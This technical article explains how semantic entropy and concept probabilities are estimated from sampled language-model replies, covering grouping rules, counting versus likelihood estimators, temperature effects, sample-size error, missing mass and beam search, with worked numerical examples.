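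To see how much the rule matters, suppose a model answers the question ten times, giving "1 October 1998" five times, "1998" three times, "October 1998" once and "1999" once.

| Grouping rule | Groups | Top-concept confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment in both directions | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Same year | 9, 1 | 0.9 |
| Same decade | 10 | 1.0 |

All three figures correctly describe the same ten replies. The first suits someone who needs the exact date, although it counts "1998" as a competing answer to "1 October 1998" when "1998" is only less specific. The second suits someone who needs the year, and the third is of little use to either person.

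If a coarser rule only merges groups that a finer rule keeps apart, the confidence in the top concept will be at least as high under the coarser rule. A designer can therefore raise a system's confidence by choosing a coarser rule. Whether the higher figure is justified depends on what counts as a correct answer. If the rule groups dates by year but a correct answer must give the exact date, a confidence of 0.9 in the year doesn't reliably indicate how often the system will be right.

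The rule can also change which answer comes first. If four replies are "1999", three are "1998" and three are "1 October 1998", requiring entailment in both directions keeps the last two answers separate, so 1999 comes first with confidence 0.4. Grouping by year combines them, which puts 1998 first with confidence 0.6.

### When the order of comparison matters

Comparing a new reply with only one member of each group is safe only if matching is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Matching is transitive in the definition of a concept, but a classifier makes mistakes and accepts some pairs that are not quite equivalent, so small differences can add up from one pair to the next.

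The same replies and classifier judgements can produce different top answers and confidences, depending on which reply comes first. Suppose the question is what caused a fire. Four replies say "faulty wiring", two say "an electrical fault" and four say "a short circuit in the heater". The classifier matches "an electrical fault" with both of the other answers, but doesn't match those two with each other. If "an electrical fault" comes first, all the replies join its group and the confidence is 1. If "faulty wiring" comes first, the two "electrical fault" replies join it and the heater replies form their own group, so wiring is the top answer with 0.6. If a heater reply comes first, the heater is the top answer with 0.6.

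Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that it was not noticeable in practice, because most of the equivalences they inspected were clear cut. Equivalences are more likely to be clear cut between short factual answers than between explanations.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures the diversity of claims that language models make, lets a claim join a group if it matches any member, not just the first. This finds some matches that comparing with only the first member would miss, but it can also link claims in long chains whose ends have little in common. The paper therefore breaks up large groups with a second clustering method.

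Some rules are not transitive even with a perfect classifier. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This solves the BSkyB problem, since "1998" now matches "1 October 1998". But "1998" also matches "3 March 1998", and the two full dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, all three answers end up in one group.

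### Graded similarity

Instead of forcing each pair of answers to count as either the same or different, a rule can give partial credit. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score a reply by its average similarity to a set of sampled replies, giving more weight to the more probable ones. For a reply y and samples y₁, y₂ and so on, the semantic density is

SD(y | x) = Σ p(yᵢ | x) K(y, yᵢ) / Σ p(yᵢ | x)

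where K measures the similarity of two replies. Qiu and Miikkulainen picture replies as points in a space, with a squared distance of 0 between equivalent replies, ½ between unrelated ones and 1 between contradictory ones. K is one minus the expected squared distance according to an entailment classifier. Because the classifier's three probabilities add up to 1, this simplifies to

K = P(entailment) + ½ P(neutral)

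In the BSkyB example, the full date entails the year, which gives a K of 1. In the other direction the relation is neutral, which gives ½. Suppose a system averages the two directions, so that dates which differ only in precision have a similarity of 0.75, and weights each answer by its share of the ten replies. The semantic density of "1 October 1998" is then

(5 × 1 + 3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 0.80

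This score of 0.80 seems sensible, since it lies between the strict rule's 0.5 and the 0.9 from the rule that compares years. The same calculation gives 0.75 for "1998", 0.70 for "October 1998" and 0.10 for "1999". The four scores add up to 2.35, so they are not the probabilities of four competing answers.

Semantic density is an average similarity that always lies between 0 and 1. It would equal the concept probability if K were 1 within a concept and 0 otherwise, and if the sum covered all possible replies with their true probabilities. Qiu and Miikkulainen also depart from concept probability by normalising the probabilities for length, and they drop the constant that would make K a proper density because they want scores that don't depend on the size of the embedding space. A semantic density of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the model would give this answer in eight runs out of ten.

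Semantic density may still rank answers well. It had the highest AUROC in 26 of 28 combinations of seven models and four datasets. With Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, it scored 0.848, compared with 0.672 for semantic entropy. Part of this gap comes from the design of the test, which scored several replies to each question. Semantic entropy gives all replies to a question the same value, so it cannot separate the right ones from the wrong ones. A simpler similarity score that ignores sequence probabilities reached 0.824.

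Partial credit still requires choosing how to define similarity. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) multiplies the entailment probabilities in the two directions and takes the square root. If the full date entails the year with probability 0.98 and the year entails the full date with probability 0.05, their similarity is about 0.22, far below the 0.75 in the example above.

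### Long answers

Whole passages almost never have exactly the same meaning. Two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace, differ on the year of a marriage and each include facts that the other leaves out. They would count as different under a test that requires each to entail the other. If ten biographies all differed in this way, each would be its own concept, and the top-concept confidence would be 0.1 no matter how reliable the individual facts were.

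It doesn't help much to generate each sentence again and compare the versions. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentence often covered a different subject, such as the person's profession instead of the family. They therefore split the passage into claims and turned each claim into questions with short answers:

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the passage.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
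3. The original model answers each question three more times, with the preceding text of the passage in its prompt.
4. The looser entailment test groups the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. The semantic entropies for the six questions are averaged into one score for the claim.

The researchers tested this method on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. They agreed with the list of claims split from the text in every case. Writing the questions was the main source of errors, because some questions missed the point of the claim.

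Farquhar and colleagues handled refusals separately. If a model repeatedly replies that the information is unavailable, those replies agree with each other, so they would produce low entropy even though the model has not answered the question. They therefore set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

The score applies to one claim and depends on the text before it and the questions that a model wrote. It is not the probability that the passage is right, or that the model would include the claim if it wrote the passage again. It also does not show whether the new answers support the claim. If two of the three new answers match the original claim and one differs, the claim and its matches form a group of three, the other answer forms a group of one, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. If all three new answers agree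 with each other and contradict the claim, the group sizes are again 3 and 1, so the entropy is the same. The share of answers in the claim's own group would distinguish the two cases, because it is 0.75 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

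## How is concept probability computed from sampled answers?

Once a rule has sorted the sampled replies into groups, each group needs a number. The usual procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the prompt, the temperature and any other sampling settings.
2. Draw n replies, each in a fresh run of the model, and keep any repeats.
3. Sort the replies into concepts with the grouping rule.
4. Give each concept a score.
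5. Divide each score by the total of all the scores, so that the results add up to 1.

The largest concept probability is the top-concept confidence. Kuhn and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues, and Lamb and colleagues all drew ten replies per question in their main question-answering experiments, but they differ more in how they score the groups of replies. A score can be based on the number of replies in a group or on the model's probabilities for them, and the choice can change which answer ranks first.

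### Counting the replies

The counting estimator is the share of the replies that belong to a concept:

p̂(c) = (number of replies in c) / n

If six of ten sampled answers are Paris, the estimated probability of Paris is 0.6. The shares of all the answers already add up to 1, so the final normalization step doesn't change them.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the procedure, the estimates would average out at the true concept probability. Let Iᵢ be 1 if the i-th reply belongs to c and 0 otherwise. The model produces a reply in c with probability p(c | x), so each Iᵢ has expected value p(c | x). The estimator is the average of the n values, so it has the same expected value. This holds for any n, although estimates from small samples vary widely.

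The proof assumes a fixed grouping rule, so it holds for extracted answers but may fail for pairwise comparison. It also applies only to a concept chosen in advance. The largest share in a sample tends to overstate the largest concept probability, because an answer is more likely to come first when it happens to appear more often than expected.

Counting generated replies takes their probabilities into account, since a string with twice the probability appears twice as often on average. Farquhar and colleagues leave this out when they describe counting as treating every reply as equally probable.

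In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generate one answer by greedy decoding and sample ten more at a temperature of 0.5. They then calculate the share of the ten that match the greedy answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. This share estimates the probability of the answer that the system will show, which may not be the most probable concept.

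### Adding up the likelihoods

If the software reports token probabilities, the sequence probability of each sampled reply is known exactly. Papers in this field usually call it the likelihood. Concept probability is a sum of likelihoods, so one obvious estimator adds up those of the strings that turned up in the sample:

L(c) = Σ p(s | x), with the sum running over the distinct sampled strings s in c.

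A program can easily compute a different sum, with one term for each sampled reply:

R(c) = Σ p(yᵢ | x), with the sum running over all sampled replies yᵢ in c, repeats included.

Both sums can also use length-normalised likelihoods, p(s | x)^(1/|s|), where |s| is the number of tokens in s. Farquhar and colleagues use these, though they concede that the normalisation has little theoretical justification. They divide by the total because length-normalised likelihoods can add up to more than 1.

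Suppose concept A has three wordings with probability 0.2 each and concept B has one wording with probability 0.4, so the true probability of A is 0.6. Suppose also that ten sampled replies match these proportions exactly, with two of each wording of A and four of B. Each wording of A has four tokens and B's has one, so the length-normalised likelihood is 0.2^(1/4), or 0.669, for each wording of A and 0.4 for B's.

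| Score | Total for A | Total for B | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Likelihoods, all replies | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 0.43 |
| Likelihoods, distinct strings | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Length-normalised, all replies | 6 × 0.669 = 4.01 | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 0.71 |
| Length-normalised, distinct strings | 3 × 0.669 = 2.01 | 0.4 | 0.83 |

None of these differences comes from chance in sampling, because the sample matches the model's distribution exactly. Adding up the likelihoods of all replies even ranks the wrong concept first.

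That sum goes wrong because it uses each string's probability twice. B's wording is twice as probable as any of A's, so it already appears twice as often in the sample, and the likelihoods then double its weight again. In a large sample, a string s contributes about n × p(s | x) terms, each of size p(s | x). The estimate for c therefore approaches

Σ p(s | x)² over the strings in c, divided by Σ p(s | x)² over all strings.

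In the example, this is 0.12 / 0.28, or 0.43. As more replies are drawn, the estimate approaches 0.43, not 0.60. Squaring penalises an answer whose probability is split among many wordings, which is the problem concept probability is meant to remove.

The sum over distinct strings approaches the true value as more replies are sampled, because every string with a noticeable probability eventually appears. With few replies, the sum is biased because it leaves out strings that haven't appeared. In samples of ten from this model, at least one of A's wordings is missing about 30% of the time. If exactly one is missing and B's wording is present, each concept totals 0.4 and the estimate for A falls to 0.5.

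*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) compared this estimator with counting in a small simulation. It used four strings with probabilities of 0.15, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45. The first two formed one concept and the last two another. Over 200 runs, the likelihood sum was more biased than counting with few samples, but its variance fell much faster.

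The length-normalised scores estimate neither the concept probability nor its squared version. A gains here because its wordings are longer. If they had one token each, the last two rows of the table would give 0.43 and 0.60, like the rows without normalisation. So when the likelihoods are length-normalised, counting doesn't in general converge to Farquhar and colleagues' likelihood estimator as the sample grows, contrary to what they state. In this example, counting converges to 0.60 and the length-normalised scores to 0.71 or 0.83. They found that the two methods detected errors about equally well, but this doesn't show that the methods estimate the same quantity.

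### When the sample covers little of the probability

The sum over distinct strings works only if the sample covers most of the model's probability. Ten short answers to a trivia question may cover most of it, but ten worked solutions to a mathematics problem won't. Suppose a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, and nine of the ten solutions have 200 tokens and end in 12, while the other has 170 tokens and ends in 15. The shorter solution is 0.9⁻³⁰, or about 24, times as probable as each of the others. Adding up the likelihoods therefore estimates the probability of 15 as 0.72, while counting estimates it as 0.1. Removing repeats doesn't change this, because all ten strings are different.

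Together, these ten strings have about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the model's total probability. The likelihood sum reflects how this probability is divided among them, and one solution gets most of it because it is short. The count still estimates how often the model would end with 12 if it ran again.

Cole and colleagues give a related reason for preferring samples to likelihoods. When a program extracts an answer from a longer reply, the likelihood is that of the whole reply. Computing the probability of the answer would require summing over all replies that lead to it, which is intractable.

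### Repeated strings in published formulas and code

The formula printed by Kuhn and colleagues sums the likelihoods of the strings in a concept, counting each string once because a concept is a set. But Aichberger and colleagues inspected the code and found that it sums over all N samples, so it adds a repeated string's likelihood every time the string occurs.

Aichberger and colleagues reinterpret this estimator in a way that removes the problem. They divide each reply's likelihood by the fraction of sampled replies that have the same string, then average the results. If a string s appears k times in N replies, each copy contributes p(s | x) / (k/N), so the k copies add up to N × p(s | x). Averaging divides this total by N, so each distinct string counts once, with weight p(s | x). The result is the sum of likelihoods over distinct strings, so it matches the original code only when no string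 repeats.

Park and Cho (2025), in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, call the original likelihood sum biased and use counting as their starting point. The bias fades as the sample grows if the sum includes each distinct string only once, but not if it includes repeats.

Lamb and colleagues define the counting score as proportional to the size of a cluster of sampled responses. This matches the cluster's share of the samples only if repeated responses are included. Without repeats, A would have three of the four strings in the example, and its estimate would be 0.75. Their likelihood score is a sum over the same clusters, so going by the formulas, it also adds a repeated string's likelihood each time the string was sampled, though a plain likelihood sum should include each distinct string only once.

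By default, LM-Polygraph, an open library of uncertainty measures, adds the likelihoods of all samples in a class, so a repeated text counts each time it appears (*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*). The "use_unique_responses" setting, which is off by default, keeps one copy of each text, and the "frequency" option counts samples instead of adding likelihoods. The documentation of another library, CVS Health's *Semantic Negentropy (Token-Probability-Based)*, describes adding the probabilities of the responses within each cluster. Read literally, that also counts a repeated response every time.

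LM-Polygraph's default doesn't divide by the total either. In the worked example, the class totals are 1.2 and 1.6, so their logarithms are positive and the semantic entropy comes out at −0.30 nats, although a true entropy over concepts can't be negative. With the switch on, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4, which give the correct 0.67 nats. An unnormalized score may still rank questions usefully, but it doesn't describe a probability distribution.

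Repeats are common in real samples. Aichberger and colleagues print five ordinary samples for the question "What happens in real life if you walk into a wardrobe?" Three are identical, "You walk into a wardrobe", with a length-normalised likelihood of 0.513. One says the person ends up in Narnia, with 0.614, and one denies that the person will disappear, with 0.537. If these are three concepts, counting gives the first an estimate of 0.60, and adding the length-normalised likelihoods of all five replies gives 0.57. Adding the likelihood of each distinct reply only once lowers the first concept to 0.31 and puts Narnia first with 0.37.

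In this case, removing repeats made the estimate worse. A plain likelihood is the probability of the whole string, so the repeats are redundant. Length normalisation removes most of that information, so the number of repeats is the best remaining evidence of how often the model gives the answer.

It is hard to tell how much the treatment of repeats has affected published results. Aichberger and colleagues compared their corrected semantic entropy with the original implementation on four of Meta's OPT models. The corrected version raised AUROC by 0.014 to 0.027 on CoQA and TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised AUROC from 0.41–0.51, no better than guessing, to 0.78–0.90. But the correction also changed the entropy formula, so the gains can't be credited to the treatment of repeats alone. By their account, the original averaged −log p(c | x)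 over the concepts found, giving each the same weight however probable it was. For the first Paris model, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that gives 1.20 nats instead of 0.33.

### The seven scores of Lamb and colleagues

Lamb and colleagues compared counting and the length-normalised sum with five new scores. In the table, k is the number of replies in a concept, S is the sum of their length-normalised likelihoods, and P is the product of those likelihoods. H is the entropy of the same likelihoods after scaling them to add up to 1. The last column shows each score for the ten replies in the worked example, repeats included, divided by the total.

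| Measure | Score | What it rewards | Estimate for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | k | Frequent answers | 0.60 |
| Likelihood-based | S | Frequent answers made of probable tokens | 0.71 |
| Mean likelihood | S / k | Answers made of probable tokens, however rare | 0.63 |
| Bayesian | (k/n) × P | Probable tokens, with a heavy penalty on large groups | 0.84 |
| Tempered, α = 0.5 | ((k/n) × P)^(1/α) | The same as the Bayesian score, with larger gaps | 0.96 |
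| Internal consistency | S × e^(−H) | Groups in which a few replies hold most of the likelihood | 0.63 |
| Gibbs, α = 0.5 | (k/n) × P^α | A compromise between the empirical and Bayesian scores | 0.74 |

Taking the mean likelihood of each group is meant to correct a bias towards large groups, but it discards group size, which is the evidence that the model gives an answer often. If ten replies have the same length-normalised likelihood, and nine give one answer while the tenth gives another, both answers get a probability of 0.5.

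The Bayesian score treats the share k/n as a prior and multiplies it by the likelihoods of the replies in the group. Bayes' rule normally evaluates every hypothesis on the same data, but this score evaluates each concept only on its own replies, so a concept with more replies has its score multiplied by more numbers below 1. Suppose nine replies give one answer, the tenth gives another, and every reply has a length-normalised likelihood of 0.7. The first answer scores 0.9 × 0.7⁹, or 0.036, and the second scores 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.07. After normalisation, the answer that the model gave nine times out of ten has a confidence of only 0.34.

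The tempered and Gibbs scores both have an adjustable parameter α, and both equal the Bayesian score when α is 1. In the tempered score, a value below 1 increases the differences between concepts and a value above 1 reduces them. In the Gibbs score, α controls only how much the likelihoods matter, and as it approaches 0 the score approaches plain counting. Lamb and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25 for each score.

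Lamb and colleagues report that choosing answers by the Bayesian or Gibbs score lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The penalty on large groups may well be the reason. The Gibbs score was still among their three most effective measures overall, along with counting and the length-normalised sum.

The internal-consistency score is meant to give less weight to groups whose replies have different likelihoods, but the printed formula gives them more, because entropy is highest when all the likelihoods are equal. For example, two replies with likelihoods of 0.5 each have S = 1 and an entropy of ln 2, so their score is 0.5. Two replies with likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1 also have S = 1, but their entropy is lower, so their score is 0.72. When all k likelihoods in a group are equal, e^(−H) is 1/k and the score equals the mean likelihood, as in the worked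 example.

Only the empirical score estimates concept probability, so a user can't read a Bayesian score of 0.84 as 84 runs out of 100 or compare it with a value from another score.

### Sampling at another temperature

At a temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T at every step and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Counting is still unbiased, but it estimates the concept probabilities of this altered distribution.

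In the worked example, suppose the first token determines the entire reply, so the model chooses among options with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. A temperature of 0.5 squares these, and the probability of A falls from 0.60 to 0.43, the same figure that double weighting produced. A temperature of 2 raises it to 0.68.

The effect also depends on the order in which the model makes its choices. If the first token instead determines the concept, with probability 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the second chooses evenly among A's three wordings, every string has the same probability as before. But at a temperature of 0.5, the probability of A rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. The same temperature change lowered it in the previous example, so string probabilities at a temperature of 1 aren't enough to work out concept probabilities at another temperature.

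Sampling temperature varies between studies. Kuhn and colleagues chose 0.5 because it gave the highest AUROC, and Lamb and colleagues fitted the temperature to data. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1, but with two filters that also alter the distribution. Top-K sampling kept only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling kept only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 0.9.

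Each of these choices can be valid. For example, if a chatbot answers its users at temperature 0.5, sampling at 0.5 estimates how often it would give each answer. But confidence scores measured at different temperatures are not comparable, and a likelihood computed at temperature 1 doesn't describe replies drawn at 0.5.

If both distributions are known, a correction called importance sampling can recover the original one. Let q(y | x) be the probability of a reply under the settings that produced it. Each reply then counts as p(y | x) / q(y | x) instead of 1:

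p̂(c) = (1/n) Σ p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x), with the sum running over the replies yᵢ in c.

In the first version of the example at a temperature of 0.5, q is 0.143 for each wording of A and 0.571 for B's wording. A reply in A has a weight of 0.2 / 0.143 = 1.4, and a reply in B has a weight of 0.4 / 0.571 = 0.7. Seven replies would typically include three in A and four in B. Their total weights are 4.2 and 2.8, so A's share is 4.2 / 7 = 0.60, which is its original probability.

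The weighting correction can't account for strings that filters such as top-K rule out, because those strings are never sampled.

Importance sampling also lets researchers steer the model towards answers it hasn't given yet. Park and Cho lower the probability of tokens that would make a reply similar to an earlier one, then weight the replies to correct for this. They also divide the weights by their total, which makes the estimates add up to 1 but introduces a small bias. Aichberger and colleagues take one reply, replace a token that matters to its meaning, and let the model finish the sentence. The new reply's weight is the probability the model gave the forced token, so a reply whose forced token had probability 0.01 counts a hundredth as much as an ordinary one. Their derivation assumes that their method would always have picked the same position to replace, which they call a strong assumption.

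### When only text is available

Counting sampled answers still works when an interface returns replies without token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues used it for all their GPT-4 results. The "frequency" option in LM-Polygraph and the matching score of Cole and colleagues also need only the text of the replies.

All the likelihood sums, the other six scores of Lamb and colleagues, and importance sampling need token probabilities. If an interface provides them, users need to know whether they describe the model before or after temperature and filters are applied, because likelihoods from one distribution are poorly suited to replies sampled from another.

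Cole and colleagues tested a second text-only score, equal to 1 minus the number of distinct answers divided by the number of samples. Ten samples with two distinct answers score 0.8, whether the split is nine to one or five to five. A hundred samples with the same two answers score 0.98. Unlike an answer's share of the samples, this score doesn't estimate a fixed value, and it tends to rise with the number of samples even if the model's distribution stays the same.

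## How many samples are needed, and can sampling be avoided?

Sampling ten replies per question is still common. *CAR* (2026), a method for reordering retrieved documents, samples ten and uses the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence. Generating ten extra replies takes many times more compute than answering the question once, yet gives only a rough estimate of a concept probability.

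### Sampling error

Write p for the probability of a concept chosen in advance, and let Iᵢ again mark whether the i-th reply belongs to it (1) or not (0). Since Iᵢ² equals Iᵢ, the variance of Iᵢ is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent replies add up, so the number of replies in the concept has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n divides its variance by n². The standard error, which is the typical size of the error, is the square root of the result:

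standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

When the true probability is 0.7, the standard error is 0.14 for ten replies and 0.065 for fifty. Halving it takes four times as many replies. With ten replies, the estimate is exactly 0.7 only 27% of the time and is off by 0.2 or more about 30% of the time. A user who sees 0.9 on one question and 0.7 on another, each from ten replies, therefore has little reason to think the model's confidence is higher on the first.

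The standard error formula is unreliable when all the replies agree, because an estimate of 1 gives a standard error of 0. A concept with a true probability of only 0.74 would appear in all ten replies about 5% of the time.

### The largest share is too high on average

Random errors partly cancel over many questions, but the upward bias in the top concept's share does not. Suppose two concepts have probability 0.5 each. Ten replies split evenly only 25% of the time, and any other split gives one concept more than half, so the larger share averages 0.62 rather than 0.5.

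| Replies | Standard error at p = 0.7 | Average top share, two concepts at 0.5 | Chance of missing a concept at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 60% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 36% |
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.56 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.54 | 0.6% |

The bias is largest when the model is least sure, so small samples make the model look most overconfident on questions where it is guessing. If two concepts have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the average top share in ten replies is 0.71, which is almost right. If ten concepts have probabilities of 0.1 each, the average is 0.27, nearly three times the true value.

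One remedy is to choose the answer with one set of replies and estimate its probability with another. For example, ten replies can determine the top concept and ten more can estimate its probability without bias. Cole and colleagues' matching score avoids the bias in the same way, by counting the samples that agree with a separately generated greedy answer. The drawback is that the replies used to choose the answer don't help to estimate its probability.

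### Concepts that never appear

A concept with probability 0.05 has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of not appearing in ten replies. If a model spreads half of its probability over ten such concepts, an average of six will be missing, with a combined probability of 0.3. *SENECA* (2026), a method for estimating entropy from small samples, calls this quantity the missing mass and defines it as the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen.

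The standard estimate of the missing mass, named after Good and Turing, is

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of concepts that appear exactly once. The idea is that a reply whose concept appears only once would have been a surprise if it had come last. If ten replies fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, then two of the ten would have been surprises, so the estimate is 0.2.

This estimate is rough for samples of ten. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error for n replies: with probability at least 1 − γ, it is no more than 1/n + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/n). For ten replies and 95% certainty, the bound is 1.70, which is uninformative because a probability estimate can't be off by more than 1. A bound of 0.1 requires about 2,600 replies. The bound covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller.

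McCabe and colleagues use the missing mass to estimate how many concepts a model could produce. If k concepts appeared in the sample, their Good–Turing estimate of the total is kn / (n − f₁), which is 4 × 10 / 8 = 5 in the example. The formula assumes that the share of concepts seen equals the share of probability seen, which is true only if all the concepts are equally likely. Unseen concepts tend to be rare, so the estimate is usually too low. The formula also fails when every reply expresses a different concept, because n − f₁ is then zero.

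They therefore combine it with a second estimate, which uses graded entailment scores to measure how far the replies split into separate groups. The combined method uses the larger of the two estimates, or the second if every reply is different.

Missing concepts make the semantic entropy look too low. The usual correction first scales down the observed shares to leave some probability for the missing concepts. It then divides each observed concept's term in the entropy by the chance that a concept with its scaled-down share would appear in the sample, so that the rare concepts in the sample also account for the ones it missed. For groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, this raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42 nats.

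McCabe and colleagues tested a version that uses their combined estimate on five models and four datasets. They compared it with a reference value, the likelihood-based entropy of 100 replies. With ten replies, it came closer to the reference than plain counting did in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. These figures don't measure the distance from the true entropy, because even 100 replies can miss concepts.

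The estimated number of concepts was also among the best signals of wrong answers and ranked above every estimate of semantic entropy in the comparison. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) blends similar estimates more gradually and reports that the gains came mostly at the smallest sample sizes.

These corrections do little for top-concept confidence. A count of concepts isn't a probability, and adjusting for missing mass doesn't reliably make the top share more accurate. In the example with two concepts at 0.5, both almost always appear more than once, so the estimated missing mass is 0 and the top share still averages about 0.62. If a concept instead has a true probability of 0.6, its share already averages 0.6, and scaling it down for missing mass would make it too low.

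### Drawing more replies only when they are needed

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, replace the single estimate with a range of possible values and their plausibility. Their method starts from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. If there are K possible concepts and cⱼ replies belong to concept j, the average of the updated distribution for that concept is

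(cⱼ + α) / (n + Kα)

where α controls how strongly the method assumes at the start that the concepts are equally likely. With five possible concepts, α = 1 and groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the top concept gets 7/15, or 0.47, and the unseen one gets 1/15, or 0.07.

The number of possible concepts, K, is unknown in practice, so the method averages over several values of K, using frequencies from 200 training questions. It also uses token probabilities, because a concept must be at least as probable as all the distinct strings seen for it combined. If the six replies in the largest group are all the same string, and the model gives that string a probability of 0.55, the method rules out any lower probability for that concept. This helps even with a single reply. If the model gives that reply a probability of 0.95, no other concept can have a probability above 0.05.

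The method keeps drawing replies until the uncertainty in its estimate of semantic entropy is small enough, so harder questions get more replies. On average, it needed 59% as many replies as Farquhar and colleagues' estimators to detect wrong answers equally well. The printed stopping rule has its inequality reversed, but the explanation makes the intention clear.

With a fixed number of replies, the method's advantage over plain counting shrank quickly as that number grew. Averaged over three models and four datasets, its AUROC was 0.071 higher with two replies but only 0.016 higher with five. The method maintains a distribution that describes concept probabilities, though with few replies they depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Ciosek and colleagues tested the average semantic entropy as the score.

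### Keeping the unseen probability separate

Likelihood-based estimators usually divide by the total so that the observed concepts add up to 1. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) skips this step because it can make a concept look dominant even when the observed concepts together have almost no probability. But the paper's unscaled totals aren't probabilities either, because they add up the likelihoods of all sampled replies and so count repeats more than once. About 10% of the groups score 1 or more.

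If each distinct string counts once, the unscaled totals give exact limits. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use an example about whose coronation William Walton wrote "Crown Imperial" for. Five sampled strings form four concepts:

| Concept | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| George VI (two spellings) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
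| Queen Elizabeth II | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Queen Elizabeth | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Edward VIII | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Strings not sampled | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In both models, dividing by the total gives George VI a probability of 0.625, and the semantic entropy is 1.07 nats. But all of the unsampled strings might mean George VI, or none of them might. Its actual probability is therefore between 0.50 and 0.70 in the first model, where it must be the top concept, and between 0.25 and 0.85 in the second, where another concept could be more likely.

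Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues keep the unsampled probability as a separate quantity that represents ignorance. To calculate entropy, they split it equally among the five possibilities: George VI, Elizabeth II, another Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else. In the second model, each gets 0.12, which raises George VI to 0.37. The answer "Queen Elizabeth" is ambiguous, so its probability is split equally between Elizabeth II and another Queen Elizabeth. The entropy is 1.27 nats for the first model and 1.52 for the second, so the method distinguishes them.

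In another example, a model wrongly names Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff. Ordinary semantic entropy is 0 because all the sampled replies have the same meaning. But strings outside the sample account for 0.202 of the probability, and the evidential version is 0.33 nats.

With five replies per question, the method beat each of seven alternatives significantly more often than chance across 40 combinations of models and datasets, though the individual gains were often small. On TriviaQA, its AUROC with Llama-2-7B was 0.832, against 0.817 for ordinary semantic entropy. With an instruction-tuned Falcon model, the scores were 0.804 and 0.786. The method needs token probabilities, and it suits only short answers, because a few sampled strings cover almost none of the total probability when answers are long.

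The 0.37 for George VI depends on the equal split, which is a convention, so it does not estimate how often the model would give that answer. The concept probability lies between 0.25 and 0.85, but that range is too wide to help much in deciding whether to trust the answer.

### Beam search instead of random samples

Random sampling often produces the same short answer several times. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30–50% of sampled replies were repeats when answers had two to four tokens. They use beam search instead. At each step, beam search extends the current partial replies by one token and keeps the M most probable results. It ends with M different strings, called beams, and their probabilities. The estimate for a concept is then

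p̂(c) = (total probability of the beams in c) / (total probability of all beams)

This is the sum of likelihoods over distinct strings, except that beam search selects the strings for their high probability instead of sampling them at random. The result no longer varies from run to run, but it leaves out any strings the beams don't cover.

Let m be the total probability of the beams, a the concept's share of that probability, and b the concept's share of the remaining probability. The concept's true probability is p = ma + (1 − m)b and the beam search estimate is a, so the error is (1 − m)|a − b|. Beam search is more accurate than M random samples if this error is smaller than their standard error, √(p(1 − p)/M).

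Nobody knows b in practice, so Fadeeva and colleagues give a condition that uses only m:

m > 1 − 1/(2√M)

For ten beams, their total probability, m, must exceed 0.842. This doesn't guarantee that beam search has the lower error, although the paper says it does. The proof compares the error of beam search with the largest standard error that sampling can have, and the actual standard error may be smaller. Suppose ten beams with a total probability of 0.85 all express one answer, and all the other strings express different answers. Beam search then gives that answer a probability of 1, which is an error of 0.15, while ten random samples have a standard error of 0.11.

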